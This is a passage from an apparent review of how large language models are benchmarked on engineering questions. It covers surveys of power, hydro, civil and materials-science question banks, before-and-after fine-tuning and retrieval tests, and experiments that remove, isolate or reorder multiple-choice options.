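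Hydro-SE Bench gives more detailed results because it covers nine subjects, with 2,700 single-answer and 1,300 multi-answer questions. The ten large models averaged 83% on power systems and 79% on both meteorology and hydraulics. They scored lower on industry standards (70%), engineering safety and management (71%), and hydraulic structures and equipment (72%).

Hu and colleagues offer a plausible reason. The physics of flowing water is the same everywhere and appears in many textbooks, whereas standards change often and equipment has a specialised vocabulary. A model may have learned an old edition of a standard or one from another country. But outdated answer keys would also lower scores, and accuracy alone cannot show whether the model or the key is wrong.

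The same bank groups questions by the skill they need. All ten large models did worst on engineering applications, such as finding the cause of a turbine failure or managing sediment in a reservoir. They averaged 73% on these, compared with 79% on basic concepts and 78% on reasoning and calculation. The applications score is probably the most relevant of the three to an engineering firm, and a single overall score would not show it.

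Qwen2.5-7B, the best model in QualBench, did worst in civil engineering, scoring 63% compared with 72% on oil and gas and 79% on fire safety. Hong and colleagues took their questions from up to ten years of past papers for each exam. They also reviewed 1,200 of the models' wrong answers by hand and found five kinds of error, including misread regulations, incorrect calculations and failure to recall factual details.

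The models can fail on ordinary questions, as two examples show. One describes equipment holding 55 litres of air, 21% of it oxygen, and asks how much nitrogen would reduce the oxygen to 11%. The air contains 11.55 litres of oxygen, which is 11% of 105 litres, so the answer is 50 litres. None of the nine models chose that answer, and five chose 65 litres. All nine also missed a question about Beijing's rules for work in confined spaces, which require a set of rescue equipment within 400 metres of each work site. Six chose 200 metres.

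The aerospace survey adds a useful measure of how badly a model goes wrong, which plain accuracy does not show. Liu and colleagues gave one point for each right option a model selected and took away three for each wrong one, because they considered a wrong answer in aircraft manufacturing worse than a missing one. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-72B both selected all the right options and no wrong ones on 32% of materials questions. But GPT-4o averaged 0.34 points per question, while Qwen averaged −0.24 because it lost more points for wrong options than it gained for right ones.

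The low materials scores need some caution, because Google's Gemini Pro Vision wrote the questions from pages of textbooks and guidelines, and experts reviewed only about 300 of the roughly 7,500 questions. Faulty answer keys among the rest would lower every model's accuracy. Another Gemini model came first and may have had an advantage on questions written by another model in its family, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished only 1.4 points behind.

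### What larger models do better

Hu and colleagues compared their ten large models with six small open ones of 7 to 72 billion weights. On reasoning and calculation, the small models averaged 50% accuracy and the large ones 78%. The difference was about 18 points on engineering applications and 15 on basic concepts. They conclude that size mainly improves reasoning and calculation.

The comparison does not isolate size, however. The small models include Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024, while most of the large ones came out in 2025, and several of those had special training to reason through problems. Comparing models from the same family removes some of these differences:

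| Change in size | Basic concepts | Engineering applications | Reasoning and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | +12 points | +10 points | +10 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | +6 points | +11 points | +16 points |

The conclusion fits the Qwen figures but not the Llama figures. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both had an overall accuracy of 65%, so the extra hardware needed to run the larger model would not have improved overall accuracy on this test.

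AECBench allows a cleaner comparison of training methods because it includes DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which have the same number of weights and nearly identical designs. R1 had extra training in reasoning, and it matched or beat V3 on 19 of the 23 tasks. On calculations in architectural and structural design, R1's accuracy was 79% and V3's was 58%, while both scored 98% on terminology. Some of the improvement that Hu and colleagues attribute to size may therefore come from reasoning training.

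The slower models in PetroBench were generally more accurate, and ranking all eight by average time per choice question gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The slower models may have reasoned for longer. Many current models let the user choose how much they reason, so the accuracy ranking may partly reflect the settings that Wang and colleagues used. A firm should record those settings in its own tests.

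Larger models help least on questions about industry standards. In Hydro-SE Bench, the large models led the small ones by only 9 points on standards, compared with 23 points in hydraulics. GLM-4-32B, the best of the small models, scored 69% on standards, compared with 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% for GLM-4.5, a much larger model from the same developer. A firm whose questions mostly concern standards may gain more from giving a small model the relevant documents than from running a large one.

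A small model can beat a much larger one. In QualBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.3% and GPT-4o 61.6%, with GPT-4o scoring higher only in oil and gas. Hong and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead to its knowledge of Chinese rules and working practice. They also warn of contamination, since the training data of models trained on Chinese text may have included these exam papers. Either would raise Qwen's score, so the survey cannot show how much each contributed.

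Hong and colleagues also had five small Chinese models vote on each answer. The majority vote scored 59.6%, and a vote weighted by each model's accuracy scored 64.0%. Both were well below Qwen2.5-7B alone, because the weaker models often outvoted it.

### From exam scores to engineering work

A low score shows that a model fails on a subject but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. A model that lacks a fact needs a document containing it, while one that cannot apply the fact needs better training or replacement. A tester has to change something and run the questions again to tell which problem the model has.

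Liang and colleagues tested nine models on questions about building codes, including their tables. Their engineers wrote questions that could be answered only from a table, such as the maximum axial compression ratio that a code allows for a wall in an earthquake zone. The models averaged 69% on questions about requirements written as text, but only 45% on questions about requirements in tables.

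The researchers then put the contents of the table in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 45% to 99% when experts had described the table in words, and to 73% when GPT-4.1 had converted an image of the table into HTML. The conversion often garbled complex layouts, particularly cells that span several rows or columns. On a second set of questions, which asked for a design decision based on a table, average accuracy rose from 41% to 87% with the expert descriptions and to 68% with the HTML.

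The models could evidently use most of these requirements once they had them in readable form, so the main problem was missing knowledge. This is more useful to a firm than the ranking, because it suggests that a retrieval system could remove much of the weakness, as long as someone converts the tables accurately.

The opposite problem also occurs, where a model can answer a question correctly but fails to apply the answer. Liang and colleagues describe a model that gave the correct seismic grade for a building (the class that decides how strictly the earthquake rules apply) when asked directly, but repeatedly got it wrong when writing a complete design proposal. The model would have answered a choice question about seismic grades correctly, but an engineer who relied on its proposal would have started from the wrong requirements.

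This is only one case, but it is consistent with the drop of about 27 points that EPRI found when power-sector questions became open-ended. Engineers also use material that these banks leave out. Hong and colleagues removed questions that relied on drawings or other images, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that water engineers work with satellite images, sensor records and video as well as text.

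Engineers also cannot rely on a model's confidence ratings to identify its doubtful answers. Hu and colleagues asked two models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. GLM-4-32B rated 81% of its answers 5, and about a quarter of those were wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's ratings followed its accuracy more closely, but its wrong answers still averaged 4.15, compared with 4.64 for its right ones. A firm that checked only the low-confidence answers would miss many of the errors.

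### How quickly the results go out of date

Model rankings go out of date quickly. In 2024, *Unlocking the Potential* tested seven models on WaterER, a bank of 863 four-option questions about water engineering. On a Chinese exam for environmental engineers, the open model Llama 3 70B came first with 46.1%, ahead of GPT-4 with 36.2%. By the end of 2025, the same Llama model ranked second from last among the sixteen in Hydro-SE Bench. The two banks have different questions, but the 2024 result is no longer a good reason to choose Llama 3.

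Developers have also long since replaced the general models tested in ElecBench. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with three sizes of Llama 2 and three sizes of GAIA, a model built for dispatching power. The benchmark's design has dated less, because it includes simulated grid operations and tests whether a model's answers stay the same when a question is reworded.

Models' weaknesses in particular subjects probably last longer than their rankings. In several of these surveys, models of different sizes and from different developers had trouble with standards and regulations. Even so, a firm should test any new model on the relevant questions before assuming that it has the same weakness.

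The gap between open and closed models also changes. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many general tests. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate by the group was three months.

Open models seem to lag further behind on tests whose questions are not public. *How far behind are open models?* uses results from 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of eight to ten months on the private ones and four to six months on the public ones. Developers of open models may tune them more closely to well-known tests, or the models' training data may contain more of the public questions. The private benchmarks may also measure different abilities.

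Neither estimate is specific to engineering. Open models took the top four places in Hydro-SE Bench and had the best choice accuracy in PetroBench, so a lag on general tests does not necessarily mean a lag on a particular firm's questions. But anyone can download the Hydro-SE Bench questions, and PetroBench draws partly on exercises from textbooks and online documents, so some of the questions may have been in the models' training data. A firm can get a fairer comparison by adding a few hundred unpublished questions from its own files.

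## Before-and-after tests of models adapted to an engineering field

In a before-and-after test, an open model answers the same questions twice, once as released and once after being adapted to a field. If the prompts, settings and scoring rules stay the same, the tester can attribute any difference larger than chance to the adaptation. A survey of different models does not allow this, because they also differ in size, age and training.

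A before-and-after test does not show what the adaptation changed. Fine-tuning on engineering text may teach a model new facts, but it may also teach the model to reply with a single letter or to write in the style of the reference answers. Either habit can raise the model's score without making its engineering answers more reliable.

### Training on energy papers

Chebbi and Kolade ran a fairly clean before-and-after test on EnergyGPT, which they made from LLaMA 3.1-8B. They used 476 questions that they had written themselves or adapted from public-domain sources, and kept these separate from the training text. The table compares the original model with the two versions they trained. Brackets show 95% intervals. Two human experts marked the written answers from 0 to 10.

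| Score | Questions | Original model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice accuracy | 233 | 73% (67–79) | 86% (81–90) | 89% (84–93) |
| Judgement accuracy | 100 | 95% (90–99) | 94% (89–98) | 94% (89–98) |
| Written answers: factual and technical quality | 143 | 3.83 | 4.76 | 4.03 |
| Written answers: communication | 143 | 4.26 | 6.17 | 5.47 |

The gain on choice questions is too large to be luck. The LoRA version got about 37 more questions right than the original, a gain of 16 points with an interval of 10 to 21. On judgement questions, each adapted version got one fewer right than the original, which had missed only five statements and so left almost no room for improvement. Chebbi and Kolade sensibly treat the judgement questions, which include the statement that energy can be created or destroyed, as a sanity check.

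The choice accuracy results suggest that the adapted models know energy terms and concepts better, and so can tell right options from plausible wrong ones. The written answers cast some doubt on this. The LoRA version had the highest choice accuracy, but the experts' marks for the factual and technical quality of its written answers rose by only about 0.2 points, which could be chance. If LoRA had taught the model a lot about energy, those answers should have improved more.

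Full fine-tuning raised factual quality by 0.93 points, so it probably taught the model something, but the score was still below 5 out of 10. In one answer, the fully fine-tuned model put the world's energy consumption in 2022 at about 5.6 trillion TWh, which is millions of times too high.

Part of the gain on choice questions may come from learning to answer in the requested format. The original model had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions. When the testers asked it to compare lithium-ion and redox-flow batteries, it replied by introducing some software code. The choice prompt asked for a letter with no explanation, and Chebbi and Kolade noticed that the adapted versions often gave only a letter. This surprised them because the training examples paired passages of text with the passages that followed, not questions with answers.

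The judgement questions count against this explanation, since the original model answered 95% of them correctly and so could evidently follow a simple instruction. But the prompt for those questions had a different layout and let the model explain its answer briefly. Settling the matter would require sorting the original model's roughly 63 misses on the choice questions into wrong letters and replies with no clear letter.

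Chebbi and Kolade compared EnergyGPT only with the version of LLaMA 3.1-8B that Meta has not trained to follow instructions. Meta also publishes a version with that training, which a firm that did no adaptation of its own would normally use. The results therefore do not show whether EnergyGPT would be a better choice than that version.

### Specialised models that score below chance

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to answer in the required form. For *MSQA*, Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025) used language models to help write 1,757 graduate-level judgement questions on materials science. The answer is yes to 878 and no to 879. The scoring software looked for the word "YES" or "NO" in each reply.

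Three specialised models scored far below Llama-3-8B, a general model that scored 63.97%. The best of the three, a chemistry model called Llasmol, scored 28.34%, and the others scored 22.82% and 8.82%.

A model that always answered "yes" would score 50% on these questions, so ignorance cannot explain a score of 28.34%. Most likely, many replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". If the replies that contained one of these words were right half the time, that score would mean that they made up only about 57% of the total. Cheung and colleagues suspect that the specialised models had overfitted, meaning that they had fitted their training examples so closely that they did worse on anything else. Llasmol, which had been trained on 14 chemistry tasks, often replied with chemical names inside special tags.

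Honeybee and Llasmol also did badly on the same bank's 1,757 questions that need a long written answer, which GPT-4o marked against a reference answer. Honeybee, the only one of the three models made for materials science, got 19.5% right and Llasmol 4.8%, compared with 60.5% for a general model of similar size. Adding relevant paragraphs from research papers to the prompt raised Llama-3-8B to 85.2%, but Honeybee fell to 2.7%. Honeybee seems to have lost much of its ability to answer questions about a passage, a kind of loss researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

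Cheung and colleagues tested three specialised models but not the general models those came from, so MSQA is not a strict before-and-after test. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the two chemistry models.

### When overlap scores rise faster than accuracy

The most complete study of how fine-tuning affects different types of question is about a university rather than an engineering field. In *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built PolyBench, a bank of 24,883 questions about the university's staff, courses and departments. They fine-tuned five open models with LoRA, first on text about the university and then on question-and-answer pairs.

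On written questions, BLEU-4 rose by an average of 163.71% and BLEU-2, which counts runs of only one and two words, by 131.84%. These increases are relative to the starting scores, and most of the rise comes from two old models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, whose starting scores were near zero. The next table gives the actual scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the prompt contained only the question.

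| Model | Judgement accuracy | Choice accuracy | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 48.1 → 47.1 | 20.5 → 24.5 | 5.2 → 16.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 48.5 → 50.3 | 20.3 → 28.7 | 3.9 → 20.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 52.5 → 55.2 | 35.4 → 40.4 | 12.6 → 19.3 |
| GLM4-9B | 52.5 → 53.2 | 36.4 → 44.0 | 12.3 → 19.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 42.5 → 60.8 | 28.8 → 40.2 | 12.4 → 17.8 |

On average, judgement accuracy rose by 4.5 points, a relative increase of about 10%, and choice accuracy rose by 7.3 points, or about 27%. BLEU-4 rose by 9.5 points, a far larger relative increase.

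Qwen2-7B accounts for nearly all of the gain on judgement questions. Its accuracy started below 50% and dropped to 21.5% when Chen and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt. As with Llasmol, a score that low suggests that the model was not answering in the required form. The other four models gained about one point on average and stayed close to chance. After training on text about the university, their written answers were much closer to the reference answers, but these models still could not reliably tell true statements about the university from false ones.

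The training data probably explains some of this. The question-and-answer pairs used for training came from the university's lists of frequently asked questions and from public forums, as did 2,661 of the 5,387 written questions in the test. Chen and colleagues do not describe how they kept the two sets apart. Even if no question appeared in both, the models could learn the usual openings, lengths and stock phrases of such answers, and matching these raises BLEU. They also warn that models can do well on a test because it resembles their training data.

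They also asked five experts to rate 100 sampled answers from 1 to 5. For LLaMA3-8B, the mean correctness rating fell from 3.53 before fine-tuning to 2.62 after, although BLEU-4 had risen by more than half. For GLM4-9B, the mean correctness rating fell from 3.58 to 2.84.

These ratings are only rough evidence. The experts rated GPT-4 at 3.12 for correctness, below the original LLaMA3-8B, even though GPT-4 got 56.8% of the choice questions right and LLaMA3-8B only 35.4%. The experts may have rewarded answers that sounded helpful. Still, there is no evidence in the results that BLEU rose because more answers were correct.

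### Small training sets and similar test questions

EcoPowerGPT, a model for power generation, has some of the highest scores in this literature. 覃, 郭 and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-Tuned Large Language Model EcoPowerGPT for Multi-energy Power Generation Field* that it scored 61.61 on BLEU-4 and 70.40 on ROUGE-L across 1,000 written questions, and answered 90.3% of 1,000 single-answer choice questions correctly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B with LoRA on question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT-3.5 had generated from papers and reports.

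The paper compares EcoPowerGPT with the original Llama 3.1-8B only on the overlap scores, so the 90.3% is not a before-and-after result. For choice questions, it compares EcoPowerGPT with six other models, including Llama 2, Mistral-7B and ChatGPT-3.5. Llama 3.1-8B is newer than several of these and might have beaten them without any adaptation.

The written questions also came from reports and papers about power generation. 覃 and colleagues traced the source of each item to make sure none appeared twice. This removes exact copies, but two different questions can still ask for the same fact from the same report in similar words. A BLEU-4 above 60 means the model's answers share many runs of four words or characters with the references. Engineers answering the same question independently would rarely agree that closely, so the training and test answers were probably alike in style as well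 as subject. The paper says the training set has 15,000 pairs, but its figures for the five kinds of power generation add up to 25,000, so the contents of the set are not entirely clear.

Another risk with a small training set is overfitting. Kizilkaya, Sermet and Demir (2025), in *Towards HydroLLM*, collected about 8,800 question-and-answer pairs on hydrology from textbooks and scientific articles, each with a supporting passage. The questions are in choice, judgement, fill-in-the-blank and written formats. The researchers used the pairs to fine-tune models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights.

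An 8-billion-weight model from DeepSeek, based on Llama, did best overall. The smallest model performed poorly, and the largest overfitted. Kizilkaya and colleagues conclude that model size should match the amount of training data. This is useful advice for a firm with a few thousand examples, which might otherwise adapt the largest model it can afford. But the models differed in type as well as size, so the result does not show that 8 billion weights is the right number for 8,800 examples.

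Training on all four formats also makes any gain harder to interpret, because the models practised the test's format as well as its subject. The HydroLLM study scored answers by accuracy and by cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and so gives credit for paraphrases. Like BLEU and ROUGE, cosine similarity can be high even when a single wrong word makes the answer wrong.

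### Retrieval tests

A before-and-after test can also measure the effect of adding retrieval. In *Knowledge Enhanced Industrial Question-Answering Using Large Language Models*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2025) built a store of 107,045 short passages from about 12,400 documents on chemicals, petroleum, metallurgy, electricity and building materials. They tested two open models on 1,000 questions, with and without their retrieval system, and ran each test five times.

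The paper's accuracy score is the share of written answers that experts judged correct. This is closer to what a firm wants to know than the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, but the paper gives no rules for how the experts decided.

| Set-up | ROUGE-L | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B alone | 32.52% | 50.52% |
| ChatGLM2-6B with question classifier | 46.40% | 66.06% |
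| ChatGLM2-6B with classifier and retrieval | 55.04% | 73.92% |
| LLaMA2-7B alone | 29.54% | 42.92% |
| LLaMA2-7B with classifier and retrieval | 54.00% | 70.60% |

The test favoured retrieval. A language model wrote the questions from passages in the store and experts revised them, so every question had an answer there. The researchers also trained the search software on 100,000 questions of the same kind, and it usually ranked the right passage first or close to it. Even so, 26% of ChatGLM2-6B's answers were wrong. An engineer's question at work may have no answer in the firm's documents, or may need facts from several of them.

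The classifier sorts questions by industry and screens out those that are not industrial. Adding it without retrieval raised accuracy by 15.5 points, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the removal of irrelevant questions. But all of the test questions came from the industrial store, so there should have been almost none to remove. The gain may instead have come from a change in the prompt or in which questions were counted. Retrieval added only 7.9 points of the total 23.4-point gain.

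ROUGE-L and accuracy rose together in every comparison, but this does not show that ROUGE-L can replace the experts, because retrieval can raise the two scores for different reasons. Facts in the retrieved passage help the model answer more questions correctly. The model can also copy the passage's wording, which raises ROUGE-L whether or not the answer is right, because the reference answer came from the same passage.

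Suppose that retrieval raises the number of correct answers from 50 to 74 in 100, and raises the ROUGE-L of every answer, right or wrong, from 33 to 55. Both averages go up, but right and wrong answers have the same ROUGE-L as each other before and after retrieval, so an engineer could not use the score to tell which answers to trust. A wrong answer might even score higher than a right one, for example if it copies the pressure limit of a different valve from the next sentence of the passage. To find out whether correct answers tend to have higher ROUGE-L, Liu and colleagues would have to compare the score with the experts' verdict for each answer. They acknowledge that conventional scores may not reflect expert assessments.

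Real exam questions avoid some of these problems because the exam writers did not work from the tester's document store. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge Repository into Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested four models, including the open ChatGLM2-6B, on 1,960 choice questions from China's exams for registered constructors, who manage building projects. With access to 275 laws and regulations, the models improved their accuracy by 27.95% on average, with gains of 21.25% on single-answer questions and 44.62% on multi-answer ones.

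This is good evidence that the models lacked the text of the regulations and could use it once they had it. It fits the AECBench results in the previous section, where models did much better when the prompt included the contents of a building-code table.

The gains may be proportional increases rather than percentage points, so the larger figure for multi-answer questions may not mean that retrieval helped more there. For example, a rise from 20% to 28.9% on multi-answer questions would be a proportional gain of about 44.6% but only 8.9 points. A rise from 60% to 72.75% on single-answer questions would be a proportional gain of 21.25%, or 12.75 points. Retrieval would then have corrected a larger share of the single-answer questions than of the multi-answer ones.

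### The same model on two teams' question banks

Many developers build both the adapted model and the test used to evaluate it. Zhou, Meng and colleagues at Tongji University in Shanghai built CivilGPT, a model for civil engineering, and Civil-Bench, a test with 14,823 objective questions and 269 written ones from 13 categories of professional exam (*Construction and Evaluation Framework of Large Language Models*, 2025). They tested 15 models on Civil-Bench and report that CivilGPT had significant advantages in knowledge, reasoning and solving complex problems.

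*Evaluation Method for LLMs of Civil and Transportation Engineering*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, reports less favourable results. The team built Civil-Eval from China's national certification exams for the same profession and found that CivilGPT improved only on simple questions, whereas OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better on both easy and complex ones. Civil-Eval is an independent check, since the two teams share no authors and Zhang's team comes from Harbin Institute of Technology and a construction company's technology arm. However, Zhang's team may have tested a different version of CivilGPT.

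Both results can be right. If most of Civil-Bench consists of simple questions, a model that improves only on those will still have a much better average. CivilGPT may also have been compared with weaker models, since Zhou and colleagues submitted their paper in December 2024, when few reasoning models were available.

Civil-Eval's result is the more useful one for a firm that wants help with difficult problems, because Zhang and colleagues report simple and complex questions separately. They also did not make both the model and the test. A team that makes both can easily choose training material that suits the test, even without meaning to.

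### Finding out what caused a gain

A gain after adaptation has at least four possible causes, each with a different check and remedy.

| Possible cause | What the model learned | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | Facts and methods that it can use on new questions | Test it on questions from documents that it did not train on |
| Answer format | To give a letter, or "true" or "false", when asked | Train a copy on questions in the same format from an unrelated field |
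| Similar test questions | The answers to particular questions | Remove test questions that closely match training ones, and score again |
| House style | The length, phrasing and layout of the reference answers | Ask experts to mark the facts without knowing which version wrote them |

The easiest check is to show the original model a few worked examples in the prompt. These can teach it what form of answer to give, but not thousands of facts about a field. If the examples raise the score as much as fine-tuning does, the fine-tuning probably taught the model little that the test can detect beyond the form of the answer.

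In Chen and colleagues' results, fine-tuning raised GLM4-9B's choice accuracy from 36.4% to 44.0%, while adding examples to the original model's prompt raised it to 44.7%. LLaMA3-8B started at 35.4% and reached 40.4% with fine-tuning and 39.2% with examples. For these two models, which had the best choice accuracy at the start, fine-tuning on the university's own text had little advantage over adding examples. But examples gave Qwen2-7B less than half the gain that fine-tuning did, and they made Vicuna-13B worse.

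A more thorough check needs a second round of training. The tester fine-tunes one copy of the original model on engineering questions and another on the same number of questions, in the same format, from a field such as accountancy. Both copies then take an engineering test in which half of the questions come from documents used in the engineering training and half from other documents. The results might look like this invented example:

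| Version | Questions from training documents | Questions from other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 60% |
| Trained on accountancy | 68% | 68% |
| Trained on engineering | 86% | 73% |

Accountancy training cannot teach a model about pumps, so the 8-point gain after that training must come from learning the answer format or from some other general effect of training. The engineering version scores a further 5 points higher on questions from other documents, which is the best estimate of the engineering knowledge that carries over to new material. Its 18-point lead on questions from the training documents is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the facts in those documents or may only remember similar questions.

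Whether that last lead is a problem depends on what the firm wants. If it trained the model on its maintenance manuals so that engineers could ask about them, the test should cover those manuals. But it should not reuse the training questions or close copies of them, because engineers will rarely word a question the way the training set did.

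## Experiments that change the form of the question

A tester can also keep the model the same and ask about the same fact in a different form. An engineer who knows that evaporation raises the dew point will get the dew-point question from the first section right whether it is a choice, judgement or written question. If a model picks the right option but writes a wrong answer, the options must have helped it.

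For a fair comparison, every version of a question has to test the same fact in the same detail, and the model needs the same settings and tools. The tester also has to allow for guessing, which raises choice and judgement scores but hardly affects scores on written answers.

### The EPRI benchmark

The clearest engineering example is a power-sector benchmark for which EPRI (2025) collected more than 2,100 questions from 94 experts. The questions cover 35 topics and draw on public sources, including EPRI's own reports.

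EPRI (2026) tested the models in three phases, which it describes as increasingly realistic. The models first answered choice questions from memory, then answered the same questions with web search. In the last phase, they wrote short answers to a subset of the questions, which EPRI had rewritten without options.

Slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) give the scores. In the first phase, two open models, Llama 4 Maverick with 80% and GPT-OSS-120b with 76%, were not far behind the closed leaders' 83% to 86%. The slides follow four models through all three phases:

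| Model | Choice | Choice with web search | Open questions with web search | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% | 21 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% | 24 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% | 25 points |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% | 36 points |

EPRI measured each fall from the choice score with web search, so access to the web does not explain it. The four falls average 26.5 points, which matches the drop of about 27 points EPRI reports. But all four models are closed, so the figure doesn't show how far Llama 4 or GPT-OSS would fall. A firm that plans to run an open model would have to measure the drop itself.

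Guessing accounts for only a small part of the drop. If the choice questions had four options each, the correction for guessing would lower 88% to 84%. GPT-5 would then fall by 17 points instead of 21, and Grok 4 by 32 instead of 36. (Grok-4.2, a later model, showed the opposite pattern on petroleum questions, with poor choice accuracy and good written answers.)

The scores in the table are weighted by difficulty. A question suited to an early-career engineer counts once, one for an experienced engineer twice, and one for a specialist three times. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of each, and a model gets 90% of the easy questions right, 85% of the medium ones and 60% of the hard ones. Its unweighted accuracy is 78.3%, but its weighted score is (90 + 2 × 85 + 3 × 60) / 6, or 73.3%.

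These weights reflect how hard a question is for people, which may differ from how hard it is for a model. In *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning*, Tuohy (2025) reports preliminary choice scores averaged over the models EPRI tested. Accuracy on outage coordination fell from 96% on easy questions to 52% on hard ones, but accuracy on emergency operations rose from 48% to 82%.

EPRI ran each test three times and reported the median with a 95% confidence interval. Repeating the test guards against an unlucky run, but not against a subset that differs from the rest of the bank. In the example above, the model's score would fall from 73.3% to 60% if the subset contained only hard questions, even with the options left in. EPRI does not explain in its public summaries how it chose the subset, or whether the 88% score and the open-ended scores are based on the same questions.

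Grading raises a similar doubt, because text matching and grading by a model can give quite different scores for written answers. According to EPRI Journal, EPRI scored the answers automatically with Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and experts could review difficult cases. Inspect supports both grading methods.

Removing the options can also make a question vague. For example, a choice question might ask what degrades transformer oil and offer oxidation, static charge, ultraviolet light and low load. The answer is clearly oxidation when the options are visible, but without them a model might write "overheating". Many engineers would accept that answer because heat speeds up oxidation, but a strict grader would mark it wrong. Some of the 27 points may come from questions like this.

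Even so, grading and selection are unlikely to explain all of a drop this large, and EPRI's interpretation is reasonable. Its chief AI officer, Remi Raphael, writes that the structure of multiple-choice questions helps raise scores, and that these scores do not necessarily show proficiency. EPRI reports that the top models score 46% to 71% on expert-level open questions. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports a narrower range for the hardest of these, with GPT-5 scoring highest at 63%.

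The models in these results are now more than a year old. EPRI adds new models to its live benchmark, *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, so firms can find current scores there. The written report has had no second edition, as EPRI's list of publications in early December 2026 included only the original benchmark paper.

### Taking the options away

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) checked for vague questions before comparing scores. They took questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two people judged whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one right answer. Fewer than half passed, which suggests that many of EPRI's questions might have become ambiguous without careful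 rewriting.

The tested models then wrote their own answers, and a grader model judged whether each one meant the same as the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching. On the GPQA-Diamond questions that passed the check, accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models, and the best scored about 60%. The drop EPRI found therefore also appears when questions are clear.

The models' ranking on MMLU-Pro also changed. Two open models, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B, dropped considerably when they had to write their answers, while small closed models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers tune closed models more for conversation. If that is right, a survey based on choice questions may overstate how well open models perform in use.

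Chandak and colleagues gave the open model Qwen2.5-7B a set of competition mathematics problems. It got about 52% right when it wrote its own answers. They then showed it each option separately and asked whether that option was correct, which turns a choice question into several judgement questions. The model accepted the right option and rejected all the others on about 50% of the problems.

Average accuracy was almost the same for the separate judgements and the written answers, but the model often succeeded on different problems in the two formats. Chandak and colleagues measured this with Scott's π, which is 0 when two sets of marks agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement with the correctness of the written answers was 0.43 for the separate judgements and only 0.26 for ordinary choice questions. Even if judgement accuracy matches written accuracy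 across a whole bank, a firm might therefore be unable to tell from the judgements which written answers are right.

### Showing only the options

The wording of the options can help a model choose correctly without any knowledge of engineering. If the options are "shut in the well and record the pressures", "ignore the flow", "open every valve" and "leave the site", a reader who knows nothing about drilling would probably pick the first, even without seeing the question.

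Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested whether models could answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. They used four open models, including Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, and three general benchmarks. If the options gave no clue to the answer, a model should do no better than always picking the most common correct letter. The models beat that baseline in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, by as much as 33 points.

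A model that scores well when shown only the options is not always using a superficial trick. Balepur and colleagues also asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. In 43 cases, Llama invented a question that one of the options answered and then chose the right option, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. Working out the question from the options takes some knowledge of the subject, though not the knowledge that the bank is meant to test.

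Chandak and colleagues ran a stronger version of the test by training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They then tested it on options it had not seen. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10% and whose makers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options. On a version of MMLU written entirely by a language model, it scored 61%.

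These figures show that the clues exist, but models don't necessarily use them. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on the MMLU-Pro options. Engineering banks with model-written questions, such as Hydro-SE Bench and FormationEval, may contain similar clues, so their makers should publish an options-only score next to the ordinary one.

### Moving and relabelling the options

A model may also prefer a particular letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence of this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, after testing 20 models, all open except GPT-3.5. They moved the right answer to the same position in every MMLU question. LLaMA 30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D.

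The option letters seemed to matter more than the positions. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and had GPT-3.5 write out its chosen option, its accuracy became much more even across positions, while its overall score barely changed. Replacing A, B, C and D with numbers or lower-case letters made much less difference. For the open models, though, they took the answer from the probabilities of the letters, and that answer can differ from the one a model would write.

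In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models and read the answers from the text. The next table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst positions. All the models except GPT-5.2 are open, and none used an extended thinking mode.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
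|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
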